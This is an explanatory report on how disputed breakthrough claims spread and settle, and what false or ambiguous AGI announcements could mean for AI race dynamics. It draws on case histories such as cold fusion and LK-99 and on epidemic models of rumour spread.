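# How premature or disputed breakthrough claims spread and what they mean for AI race dynamics

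## What a disputed breakthrough claim is and how one could speed up an AI race

A breakthrough claim is a public statement that someone has achieved a result long thought out of reach. Scientists and companies make such claims about new materials, mathematical proofs and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). Outside checks confirm some claims and refute others. Some stay in dispute for years, and a few have no agreed test. Investors, competitors and governments often act before a claim has been confirmed or refuted.

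Waiting to see whether a claim holds up is especially hard in AI, because the companies that train the most capable models, and the governments of the United States and China, already watch one another for signs that somebody is pulling ahead. The largest claim any of them could make is to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. If a company announced AGI, its rivals might respond by spending more or testing less, even if the claim was wrong or nobody could tell whether it was right.

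### Four cases that look alike on the first day

Some claims are false. In 1989, for example, two chemists in Utah announced cold fusion, nuclear fusion at room temperature, but other laboratories failed to reproduce it.

A claim is premature if someone announces it before the necessary evidence exists, but it can still turn out to be true. In June 1993 the mathematician Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem then more than 350 years old. A reviewer found a gap in the proof that summer, and Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor closed it in September 1994.

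Specialists can also dispute a true claim. Wilbur and Orville Wright first flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903, and by late 1905 they could stay in the air for more than half an hour. They then stopped flying and refused to show the machine without a contract because they feared others would copy it. Much of the European aviation press thought they were bluffing until Wilbur flew before a crowd near Le Mans in August 1908.

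Ambiguous claims differ from the other kinds because no experiment could show them true or false. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

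On the day of the announcement, the four cases look much the same to a rival. A competitor that dismissed every extraordinary claim would have missed the Wright brothers' airplane, but believing every claim would have led it to buy palladium for cold fusion in 1989.

### Replication and settlement time

Replication is an attempt by others to obtain the same result by the same or an equivalent method. Its speed depends on how much the claimant discloses and what an attempt costs. The 2023 claim that LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor came with a recipe that many laboratories could follow cheaply, whereas the Wright brothers disclosed almost nothing about their airplane.

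AI falls between those two. Outsiders can rerun a test on a model once the company sells access to it, but they can rarely repeat the training, which costs far more than a university can spend. If the company keeps the model in-house and publishes only a score, they can't rerun the test either.

The settlement time of a claim is the time from its announcement until most specialists agree on whether it holds. It was more than a year for Wiles's claim and over four years for the Wrights', nearly all because of secrecy rather than any difficulty in verifying that an aeroplane could fly. An ambiguous claim can stay disputed indefinitely unless people agree on a test or lose interest in the question.

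### Who is racing, and what counts as escalation

Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to move faster or take less care because it believes that others are close or ahead. This pressure depends on belief, so a race can exist even if one side is not racing.

It is disputed whether the United States and China are racing to build AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists advocates of racing, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who both say that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do. A US commission on relations with China asked Congress in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan declares that the country must win. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds it far from clear that the two states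 are racing. It finds nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no obvious sign in public that China is trying to get to superintelligence first. It also notes that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, says that Beijing might be content to let the Americans arrive first and then exploit their work.

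Hardly anyone doubts that AI companies are racing each other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls this the only race to AGI and places it mostly among firms headquartered in the United States. If that is right, a false breakthrough claim would do damage mainly by affecting product releases and safety rules. If states are racing too, it could also affect public spending, export controls and, in the extreme case, the use of force.

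Escalation means any step that raises the pace or the stakes. Spending is the most visible kind. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that President Trump endorsed, as an investment that its backers justify by the need to stay competitive. Companies can also escalate by releasing models earlier. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held one back for many months. He acknowledges that better testing procedures explain part of the change.

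Companies can also weaken their safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. One executive said that promises made alone made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic was responding to competition in general, not to any single announcement. The gravest escalation is to attack a rival's AI project. Mueller discusses how to deter such preventive attacks, which could range from sabotage and hacking to missile strikes on data centres.

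### AGI has definitions but no agreed test

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is hard to test because it doesn't specify which humans to compare against or how to count "most". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the phrase "human-level intelligence" has the same problem, since there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to add up different abilities, and no fixed budget of time and tools for the comparison.

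Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, gives two other definitions of AGI. For Dario Amodei of Anthropic, it is a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft would accept one that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that, by some older definitions, the field reached AGI several years ago.

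OpenAI and Microsoft once had a strong financial reason to define AGI, since Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse when AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces their attempts to do so. The press reported that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would arrive once OpenAI's systems could earn its early investors about $100 billion. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause. So by that September, when OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", no contract required anyone outside the company to check the claim. In an exchange that Siegler (2026)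 relates in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, the president also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

To show how much definitions of AGI differ, Aguilera Briones tested one strong claim against five families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held under definitions based on task performance. It failed under three other families: those that rank systems by level of capability, those that profile them as psychologists profile people, and those that measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI had replaced human labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and the individual verdicts may already be out of date because the sources are from 2024 and 2025. The finding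 that the definitions disagree is more durable, because they measure different things.

Aguilera Briones expects that better evidence about AI systems will not by itself end the disagreement. That seems too strong for the most capable systems, since one that did nearly all work better than people and learned new skills as fast as they do would meet almost every definition of AGI. The problem arises before then, when a system meets some definitions but not others, so a company can truthfully say that it has AGI while its critics truthfully deny it.

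AI is also harder for governments to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, and assessments of what it can do are imprecise. Brundage argues that outsiders can estimate how much computing power a rival owns, because chips and large data centres are hard to hide. But he concedes that such an estimate leaves out the rival's training methods, which are usually what a claimed breakthrough is about.

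### From announcement to escalation

To speed up a race, a mistaken or undecidable claim has to spread beyond the specialists who could judge it. Rivals then have to believe it, or at least think it likely enough to plan for, and act on it. Later, specialists settle the matter, and the rivals either undo what they did or leave it in place.

A false breakthrough claim does lasting damage only if it spreads widely, rivals believe it, they act on it early, and they never undo those actions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step happens half the time once the previous ones have happened. One false claim in sixteen then does lasting damage. With five independent false claims a year, the chance that at least one does lasting damage is about 28%.

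DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 with a strikingly low reported training cost, partly followed this pattern. Commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" and US technology shares fell sharply. Later analysis suggested that the model was predictable from the known relation between computing power and performance, while the cost figure remained disputed. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recounts that several analysts saw the episode as a reason to tighten export controls on China rather than a reason for the United States to speed up.

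The link from belief to action is unusually easy to inspect, because some companies have put it in writing. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise covers the situation in which Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it lasts only while the company believes it has a significant lead. A rival's announcement would not need to be true to end it. It would only need to leave Anthropic unsure. (Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, so the end of the promise is not a decision to speed up.)

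In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed.

Belief in a breakthrough claim can even encourage restraint. OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, for example one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The details are left to case-by-case agreements. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

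How strongly a government would react depends on what it thinks it would lose by coming second. If the first country to reach AGI could dominate the rest permanently, almost any risk might look justified. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, rejects that premise. He argues that nuclear weapons would still deter invasion, so a rival's lead gives less reason for extreme measures. Mueller in effect replies that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the facts.

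### Reaction time against settlement time

Reaction time is the time from the announcement until rivals, investors or governments act on it. If it is longer than the settlement time, which is how long it takes to establish whether the claim is true, a correction can arrive before anyone acts. Otherwise, rivals act on a claim that nobody has yet established. If the claim turns out to be false and their actions are hard to undo, it does lasting harm.

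Both conditions are needed. An investor who sells on Monday can buy back on Friday, at some loss. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can never recall them. A safety pledge falls between these cases, because a company can restore one it has dropped, but only by slowing down while its competitors do not. For an ambiguous claim, *S* has no upper limit, so the first condition holds as soon as anybody reacts. The outcome then depends on whether they can reverse course without waiting for a verdict, since there may never be one.

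Waiting for a disputed claim to be settled is risky because some of these claims are true. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *L* the loss from responding late to a true claim, and *C* the unrecoverable loss from responding to a false one. Reacting at once makes sense when *p* × *L* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when *p* exceeds *C* / (*C* + *L*). A government that thinks being late would be ten times as harmful as a false alarm should react at once to any claim it gives more than a one in eleven chance of being true, even if it thinks the claim is probably wrong.

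This also clarifies a disagreement between Sarah Kreps and Brundage. Kreps thinks the danger is the murky period before AGI, when states misjudge one another, and that fast and fairly open development would shorten that period. Brundage thinks the danger is the speed itself, because it leads companies to cut corners. Kreps's remedy works only if rivals can observe one another's progress, and she assumes they can to a moderate degree. If competition made companies more secretive, *R* would shrink and *S* would grow.

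### The evidence and its weak points

No one has yet documented a false AGI claim from its announcement through to its consequences, so the evidence is fragmentary. Case histories from other sciences show how long it took to check claims, but historians write about the famous failures and overlook the obscure ones. Counts of citations and social media posts measure attention rather than belief. Event studies measure how far prices moved around an announcement beyond what the wider market explains. They show how investors reacted within days, but they reveal little about what rival laboratories did, and other news on the same day can distort the results.

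Government archives provide the most direct evidence of how disputed claims affect a race, since they can show what officials believed about a rival and what they then ordered. However, there are few cases, and they mostly concern weapons that could eventually be counted. Formal models and simulated races can isolate the effect of a single unverified claim, but they rely on assumptions about what the players want. The record of AI claims up to late 2026 is the most relevant evidence but also the most limited, because companies often announce results on systems that only they can fully inspect and seldom disclose what they changed in response to a competitor's announcement.

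## Case histories: how long replication took to settle famous claims

Specialists took twenty-five days to agree that LK-99 was not a room-temperature superconductor, and about eleven years to agree that polywater, a supposed new form of water, was ordinary water with impurities in it. Most famous disputed claims took between these two lengths of time to settle. Cold fusion and LK-99 are useful to compare first because both promised enormous benefits, both seemed testable on a laboratory bench, and many groups began trying to repeat each one within days. They differed mainly in how much the claimants disclosed.

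### Cold fusion, 1989

On 23 March 1989 two chemists, Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton, told a press conference that they had fused atomic nuclei in a glass jar. Fusion ordinarily needs temperatures of millions of degrees. The jar held heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. An electric current drove the deuterium into a palladium rod. They said its nuclei fused there and produced heat at about four times the power going in.

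Pons and Fleischmann went public before they had a paper in print. According to Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask*, they had agreed with Steven Jones, a physicist doing similar work at nearby Brigham Young University, that both teams would mail manuscripts to *Nature* from Salt Lake City airport on 24 March. Pons and Fleischmann held their press conference the day before. When the editor of *Nature* asked for more detail, they replied that they were too busy and withdrew their manuscript.

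Other laboratories therefore started without instructions for the experiment. Some researchers worked out the size of the cell from newspaper photographs. A couple of junior researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) began the work "as a lark", according to Engineering & Science's *Quest for Fusion* (1989), and the group at first guessed the wrong ingredient for the liquid. More than two weeks after the announcement, Keith Thomassen of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory complained in the Los Angeles Times' *80% Energy Gain in Fusion Test Reported* (1989) that he still had only "bits and pieces" of information.

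Physicists could test Pons and Fleischmann's claim of cold fusion without reproducing their recipe, by comparing the heat and neutrons they reported. Two fusing deuterium nuclei release a neutron about half the time, so one watt of fusion heat should come with about a trillion neutrons per second. That would give a lethal dose within an hour to anyone standing a metre away. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989) later pointed out that Pons and Fleischmann had reported about a billion times fewer neutrons than their heat required.

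For a few days the claim nevertheless looked confirmed. On 10 April a group at Texas A&M University announced at a press conference that it had measured 60 to 80% more energy out than in. Hours later a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology held its own press conference to say it had detected neutrons. Georgia Tech withdrew its result on 13 April because its detector gave false readings when the temperature changed. Livermore had already seen the same effect when its neutron count rose in a warm room and fell back after somebody brought in a fan.

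The American Physical Society met in Baltimore on 1 and 2 May. Nearly forty speakers took part in the cold fusion sessions and offered very little support for the claim, according to the society's *Press Release for Special Sessions on Cold Fusion* (1989). Pons and Fleischmann had declined to come. The Caltech chemist Nathan Lewis reported weeks of measurements with many kinds of electrode and liquid, none of which showed fusion. He then explained how the Utah team might have been misled. Without stirring, one part of the jar is hotter than another, so a badly placed thermometer reads too high. The team's high ratio of heat output to power input also depended on an assumed voltage that Lewis thought was about six times too low, which would understate that input.

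Physicists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) challenged the nuclear evidence. Neutrons passing into water should produce gamma rays of a particular energy. The published gamma-ray peak was narrower than the instrument could have recorded and lacked a feature that should accompany such a peak, and the neutron rate calculated from it was forty times too high.

Douglas Morrison, a physicist at CERN, described at Baltimore how wrong results usually unfold. A striking announcement brings quick confirmations, negative results gradually catch up, and then an avalanche of negative reports follows. He gave polywater as a precedent. Cold fusion fitted this pattern reasonably well, although the avalanche did not arrive everywhere at once. Morrison found almost no positive results in Western Europe but many in Eastern Europe, Italy and Asia.

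Chemists and physicists also reached different verdicts in the same month. A week after Baltimore, several groups reported excess heat at a meeting of the Electrochemical Society in Los Angeles. Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* reports that Pons and Fleischmann said there that they no longer had confidence in their neutron measurements but stood by the heat. That concession removed the one part of the claim that had a sharp test and left only a heat measurement that is easy to get wrong.

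The most damaging results of the summer came from people close to the two chemists. Michael Salamon and other Utah physicists kept sensitive detectors in Pons's own laboratory for five or six weeks and "ruled out the normal fusion channels", Salamon said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fusion Claims Debunked?*. Pons later said that the cells had given off excess heat for two hours, during a power failure that had switched the detectors off. But the detectors contained sodium, which stays radioactive for many hours after absorbing neutrons, so a strong burst of neutrons should have left a trace.

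David Williams, a friend of Fleischmann at the Harwell laboratory in England, had learned of the experiment ten days before the press conference, and Fleischmann helped him at the start. On 15 June, after spending about half a million dollars, Harwell announced that it had found nothing and was stopping. Four days later, the Texas A&M group that had made the April announcement withdrew its heat result while members of a US government panel were visiting.

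Morrison (1990), in *Review of Cold Fusion*, sorted the heat experiments by design. All eight laboratories that reported excess heat had used open cells, from which gas escapes, and had let the temperature drift. Five laboratories that held the temperature constant found no excess heat, and neither did two that used sealed cells. Morrison was an outspoken sceptic, and he could include only the reports that reached him. Still, the excess heat disappeared with better instruments, as one would expect if it came from measurement error.

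Energy Secretary James Watkins had asked for an expert review on 24 April, and the panel gave its draft verdict on 12 July. On 8 November the Energy Research Advisory Board unanimously approved the final report, which called the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive". The panel found some experimental flaw in every positive heat report it could study in detail. Yet Norman Ramsey, one of its two chairmen, insisted on a preamble admitting that the panel could not categorically disprove every claim. Even supporters said the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any negative experiment as "merely not working".

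How long the Utah claim took to settle depends on whose agreement counts. Forty days after the press conference, eight of the nine leading speakers at Baltimore said they considered it dead. The government's verdict came after seven and a half months, in a report that the Energy Department formally accepted in a letter from James Decker (1990) dated 22 March, one day before the anniversary of the press conference. A small group of researchers never accepted the verdict. The department reviewed the claim again at their request and reached much the same conclusion in December 2004, according to Physics Today's *Cold Fusion Gets Chilly Encore* (2005).

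Governments reacted much faster. By late April a congressional subcommittee had agreed to move $5 million from conventional fusion research to cold fusion, but the full committee refused. The department's laboratories spent about $1 million a month trying to repeat the experiment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*, and the panel estimated total US spending at tens of millions of dollars. In August, a month after the panel's draft verdict, Utah set up a National Cold Fusion Institute, which stayed open until June 1991.

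### LK-99, 2023

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance and expels magnetic fields. All confirmed superconductors need extreme cold or enormous pressure. On 22 July 2023, researchers linked to a Seoul start-up posted two preprints, which no journal had yet reviewed, claiming that LK-99, a compound of copper, lead, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to 127 °C. Their main evidence was a steep fall in resistance at 104.8 °C and a video of a small disc tilting above a magnet.

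One of the authors said within days that the first preprint contained many defects and that a colleague had posted it without his permission. But the team had published a recipe, which took three rounds of baking, the longest lasting two days, and used powders that many laboratories could buy.

The first careful attempt to replicate LK-99 appeared on 31 July. A group at India's National Physical Laboratory made a sample whose X-ray pattern matched the original, including small traces of copper sulphide, but it did not levitate a magnet (*Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99*, 2023). At the University of Manchester, Timokhin, Chen and colleagues also found no sign of superconductivity (*Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99*, 2023). *On the synthesis methodologies to prepare Pb9Cu(PO4)6O* (2023) compared several routes to the material, and none produced a sample that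 floated.

These failures did not settle the claim, because impurities vary between batches of LK-99 and a supporter could say that the other laboratories had made the wrong material, as cold fusion's supporters had said of failed cells. Meanwhile, unverified videos of "levitating" samples circulated online.

The argument ended when chemists and physicists explained the original observations, as Garisto reported in *Nature* that August. On 7 August, a team at Peking University reported that a magnet tipped its own samples up on one edge, without lifting them clear, because they were ferromagnetic, like iron. Derrick VanGennep, a former Harvard physicist, had imitated the Korean video with a disc of compressed graphite and iron filings.

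The chemist Prashant Jain of the University of Illinois explained the drop in resistance at 104.8 °C. He recognised the temperature because copper sulphide changes its crystal structure at almost exactly that point, and its resistance falls sharply as it cools through the change. The published recipe makes a lot of copper sulphide, since it leaves 17 parts of copper and 5 of sulphur for each part of pure LK-99.

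On 8 August a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested that explanation by varying the amount of copper sulphide in its samples. Resistance changed smoothly in a sample with 5% copper sulphide but plunged near 112 °C, close to the Korean result, in one with 70%. *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S* (2023) rules out superconductivity in copper sulphide itself on two grounds. The compound's resistance falls a thousandfold or more but never reaches zero, and the jump occurs at temperatures about 13 degrees apart in cooling and warming, a mark of a structural change like freezing and melting.

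On 14 August, a group at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart reported growing pure crystals by a method that kept sulphur out. The crystals were transparent, purple and highly insulating. The group concluded in *Single crystal synthesis, structure, and magnetism of Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O* (2023) that room-temperature superconductivity in LK-99 was "highly unlikely". By 16 August, twenty-five days after the preprints, specialists had told *Nature* the matter was settled.

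Some of the cleanest evidence came later. In September, *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) reported that the resistance jump disappeared after samples were washed in ammonia to remove the copper sulphide. In November, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) reported that samples made by the published recipe reproduced the odd behaviour, as did pure copper sulphide, while a sample without copper sulphide was an extremely good insulator.

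LK-99 does not follow Morrison's three stages. The early laboratory reports were mostly negative, and the apparent confirmations came largely from online videos.

### Seven other disputed claimants

The table covers nine claims by seven claimants. The time in brackets runs from the announcement to the settlement.

| Claim | Announcement | First serious doubt | Settlement | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
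| Polywater, a dense, syrupy form of water | 1962 in the Soviet Union; 1966 in the West | March 1970: analysts found impurities | August 1973 (about 11 years) | Boris Deryagin, its chief advocate, accepted that impurities explained it |
| Jan Hendrik Schön's transistors, with a working layer one molecule thick | October 2001, after related claims from 2000 | Spring 2002: physicists saw identical noise in different experiments | September 2002 (11 months) | An outside committee found fabricated data |
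| Hwang Woo-suk's stem cells, cloned to match patients | May 2005, after a first claim in February 2004 | November and December 2005 | January 2006 (8 months) | A university inquiry, including DNA tests |
| OPERA, neutrinos faster than light | September 2011 | September 2011, from theorists | June 2012 (9 months) | A badly connected cable, and normal speeds in new measurements |
| BICEP2, a trace of gravitational waves from the birth of the universe | March 2014 | May 2014 | January 2015 (10 months) | Satellite data showing that dust in our galaxy could explain the signal |
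| Ranga Dias's hydrogen-rich superconductor at 15 °C, under extreme pressure | October 2020 | 2021 | September 2022 (23 months) | *Nature* retracted the paper over its data processing |
| Dias's lutetium-based superconductor, at far lower pressure | March 2023 | March 2023: failed replication | November 2023 (8 months) | Most of his co-authors asked for a retraction |
| Majorana states, reported by a Dutch team working with Microsoft | March 2018 | April 2020: *Nature* published a warning | March 2021 (3 years) | Fuller data, after which the authors retracted |
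| Microsoft's Majorana chip | February 2025 | February 2025 | None in 2025 | Nothing yet |

Several of these times depend on the starting date. Polywater drew little notice outside the Soviet Union until 1966 and became a sensation only in 1969, so it took eleven years to settle in total but only about four from the start of the publicity. The Schön case took eleven months by the count used here, but more than two and a half years counting from his first doubtful papers.

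A retraction can also leave the scientific question open. Majorana states are a predicted collective behaviour of electrons that could make quantum computers less prone to error. The 2018 paper reported that electrical conductance had levelled off at the exact value theory predicted. Two outside physicists, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, obtained more of the data and found that measurements left out of the paper undermined the pattern. The retraction removed that evidence but did not show that the states cannot exist.

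In February 2025 Microsoft announced a chip built on Majorana states, but the accompanying paper in *Nature* made a narrower claim about reading out a property of the device. The journal's editors stated in the published review file that the results were not evidence for such states, and several physicists disputed the company's method for identifying them.

### What made settlement fast or slow

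Eleven claims are too few for statistics, and the conditions that might speed up settlement tend to occur together. A published recipe seems to help. The LK-99 claim had one and was settled in twenty-five days, while Pons and Fleischmann kept theirs vague and other laboratories spent weeks guessing. But Schön published his methods, and groups in several countries tried them without success. Many assumed that their own samples were worse than his, and the failures stayed mostly private until somebody noticed duplicated noise in his data. OPERA's claim collapsed within nine months, even though nobody could follow a recipe to send neutrinos through 730 kilometres of rock.

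An experiment that is easy to repeat also helps settle a claim, but with polywater the difficulty of checking a sample mattered more than the ease of making one. Polywater formed in fine glass tubes, and a patient student could make some. But each tube yielded only a tiny speck, too little for most chemical analyses of the time, so laboratories could easily make it without being able to tell what was in it.

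Many capable laboratories should find an error faster than a few, and for LK-99 they did. BICEP2 was different because data from one other instrument, the Planck satellite, settled the question. Planck had mapped dust across the whole sky, and more telescopes at the South Pole observing at the same single frequency could not have replaced that map. Having many laboratories also helps only if they publish their failures. Morrison estimated that about 80% of cold fusion experiments never appeared in print and that most of those were negative. In 2023, laboratories could post a failed LK-99 synthesis within days, and volunteers kept online lists of the attempts.

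Cold fusion had the clearest criterion of these cases, because fusion without neutrons contradicted what physicists knew about the reaction. Superconductivity also has clear criteria, but the first Dias claim was still slow to settle. Only a few laboratories could repeat the measurements, which were made on specks squeezed to more than two million times atmospheric pressure, and critics spent much of 2021 trying to get the raw data. In the Majorana dispute, the criterion itself is weak because more ordinary electron states can imitate the expected signal, so even an honest and careful measurement may leave specialists divided.

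Claims are usually settled sooner when the claimants help their critics. The OPERA team asked other physicists to look for its mistake and then found the loose connection itself. The BICEP2 team pooled its data with Planck's. The LK-99 team refused to give a Korean verification committee a sample until a journal had finished reviewing its paper, but its claim was still refuted faster than the others because the recipe was public and other labs could make the material themselves.

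The two long case histories suggest that settling a claim also requires an explanation of why the original result looked right. Failed replications of LK-99 had been accumulating for a week before the copper sulphide explanation appeared, but they had persuaded few people who were not already doubtful. Loose cables, galactic dust and dirty glass tubes explained the original results behind other claims. Cold fusion never had a single such explanation. Critics offered half a dozen, from unstirred liquid to radon in the air, but each covered only part of the reported evidence, which may be one reason some believers held out. The second Dias paper is an exception, because it lost credibility when replications failed and its own authors withdrew it, before anyone had fully explained the data.

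How quickly a claim is settled seems to depend mostly on whether people outside the claimant's team can get the decisive evidence. Any lab with a furnace could make and test LK-99, and the evidence that settled BICEP2 was in the Planck archive. For Schön, Hwang, the first Dias paper and the 2018 Majorana paper, much of the evidence was in the claimants' own files, and it came out only when an institution or a persistent critic demanded it. This rule comes from the same few cases it explains, so it deserves less trust than a prediction that has survived a test. If it holds, a company's published scores for an AI model that nobody else can use are closer to the first Dias paper than to LK-99, because outsiders cannot check them.

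### Which cases become famous

The list above is a poor sample of breakthrough claims. When laboratories confirm a claim quickly, most people remember it only as a discovery. Errors in dull claims may go unnoticed for decades because nobody checks them. Books and committee reports mostly cover claims that were large, public and false. These claims could have been settled faster than average, because fame attracts laboratories, or more slowly, because people remember long disputes. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

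The table's bias toward false claims is easier to see, because every settled claim in it failed. A reader who relied on it would give the next astonishing announcement almost no chance of being right.

High-temperature superconductivity was a surprising claim that other laboratories confirmed within months. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found that the resistance of a ceramic began to fall steeply at about 35 degrees above absolute zero. The record for a superconductor had been 23 degrees since 1973, and physicists were used to false alarms. Bednorz and Müller put the word "possible" in the title of their paper, which appeared that September. They had measured a drop in resistance but had not done a magnetic test, so their evidence was weaker than what the LK-99 team later claimed to have. By the end of the year a group at the University of Tokyo had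 shown that the material expelled magnetic fields. Early in 1987 Paul Chu's group in Houston reached 93 degrees with a related ceramic, and Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that autumn. When Pons and Fleischmann announced cold fusion at a press conference in 1989, this recent success made some scientists readier to believe that a simple experiment could overturn accepted physics.

True claims can take years to settle. In April 1982 the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman saw in an electron microscope a pattern that crystallographers believed no crystal could produce. He published it in November 1984. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, insisted for the rest of his life that Shechtman had misread ordinary crystals that had grown into one another. Most crystallographers accepted Shechtman's claim in 1987, when other groups grew samples large enough for X-ray tests. Shechtman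 had published how to make the alloy, many laboratories could repeat the experiment, and he cooperated with anyone who wanted to check it. Even so, the claim took nearly three years to settle, longer than most of the false claims in the table.

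## Measurements of spread: citation counts, epidemic models and social media data

While specialists check a claim, other people hear about it and repeat it. Since the 1950s, researchers have used epidemic models to study this spread. They treat a person who repeats a claim as infectious, and estimate how quickly such people lead others to repeat it and how soon they stop repeating it.

### The epidemic model

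The basic equation is

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

*I* is the number of active believers, people who currently accept the claim and pass it on. *S* is the number who have not yet heard it, and *N* is the total population. β (beta) is the number of people each active believer would convince per day if everybody were still new to the claim. Only a fraction *S*/*N* of the population is new to it, so the first term gives the number of new believers per day. γ (gamma) is the rate at which believers lose interest or change their minds, so the second term gives the number who stop each day.

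Suppose β is 0.9 and γ is 0.2 per day, both invented values. While almost nobody has heard the claim, *S*/*N* is close to 1 and the number of active believers grows at a rate of 0.7 per day, doubling about once a day. After ten days at that rate, there are about 1,100 active believers for each one at the start.

If a refutation on day 3 raises γ to 1.0, believers give up after one day on average instead of five, and they stop slightly faster than they recruit. Their number peaks on day 3 at about 8 times the starting figure and falls to about 4 times by day 10. If the refutation came on day 4, the peak would be twice as high.

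The claim still reaches new people after the refutation. By day 10, about 47 people have believed it at some point for each initial believer, and about 37 of them first heard it after the refutation. The claim keeps spreading this long because I set γ only just above β, and a more persuasive refutation would shorten the spread. These calculations also assume that most people have not yet heard the claim. With 10,000 initial believers in a population of a million, the first calculation would give 11 million believers.

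In the model, a claim can't take off if the fraction of people still open to it is below γ/β. With the original numbers, 78% of the population would have to be sceptical in advance to stop it.

### Fitting the model to real ideas

Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, tested such models on Feynman diagrams, the sketches that physicists use to organise calculations about particles. They searched the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union page by page and counted the authors who used the diagrams. A citation search would not have worked, because some authors cited Feynman without using his method and others used it without citing him. The counts cover 1949 to 1954 for the United States and Japan, and 1952 to 1959 for the Soviet Union.

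They fitted the basic model, extended to let people enter and leave the field, and two richer ones. One adds people who have met the idea but not yet adopted it. The other adds both these people and sceptics, who win over newcomers just as adopters do. The model with sceptics fitted best. For the American data it cut the average error from 2.8 to 1.5 authors per data point, although it has twelve adjustable parameters, compared with seven in the basic model. The improvement for Japan and the Soviet Union was small.

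Japan, where young physicists had new ways to share results, had the most recruits per adopter in every model. But the average estimate for Japan varied widely, from 17 in the basic model to 65 in the third and 105 in the second.

Six years of data could not show whether the adopters or the sceptics would eventually win, because both outcomes fitted about equally well. Bettencourt and colleagues therefore restricted the published estimates to the outcome they knew from history, which someone watching the curve in 1954 could not have known.

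A disputed breakthrough claim probably spreads quite differently from a calculating technique. Physicists learned the diagrams from one another and then used them for years. There is only one recorded case of a few physicists learning the method well enough from print alone. A headline, however, is something anyone can repeat immediately and forget within days.

Jin, Dougherty and colleagues (2013), in *Epidemiological Modeling of News and Rumors on Twitter*, applied the model with sceptics to tweets about eight news stories from 2012 and 2013. Four were true, including the Boston Marathon bombing and the resignation of Pope Benedict XVI, and four were false, including a report that Fidel Castro was close to death and the prediction that the world would end on 21 December 2012. The model fitted the tweet counts with an average relative error of 4.5%, compared with 6.9% for a simpler model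 with no undecided group and no sceptics.

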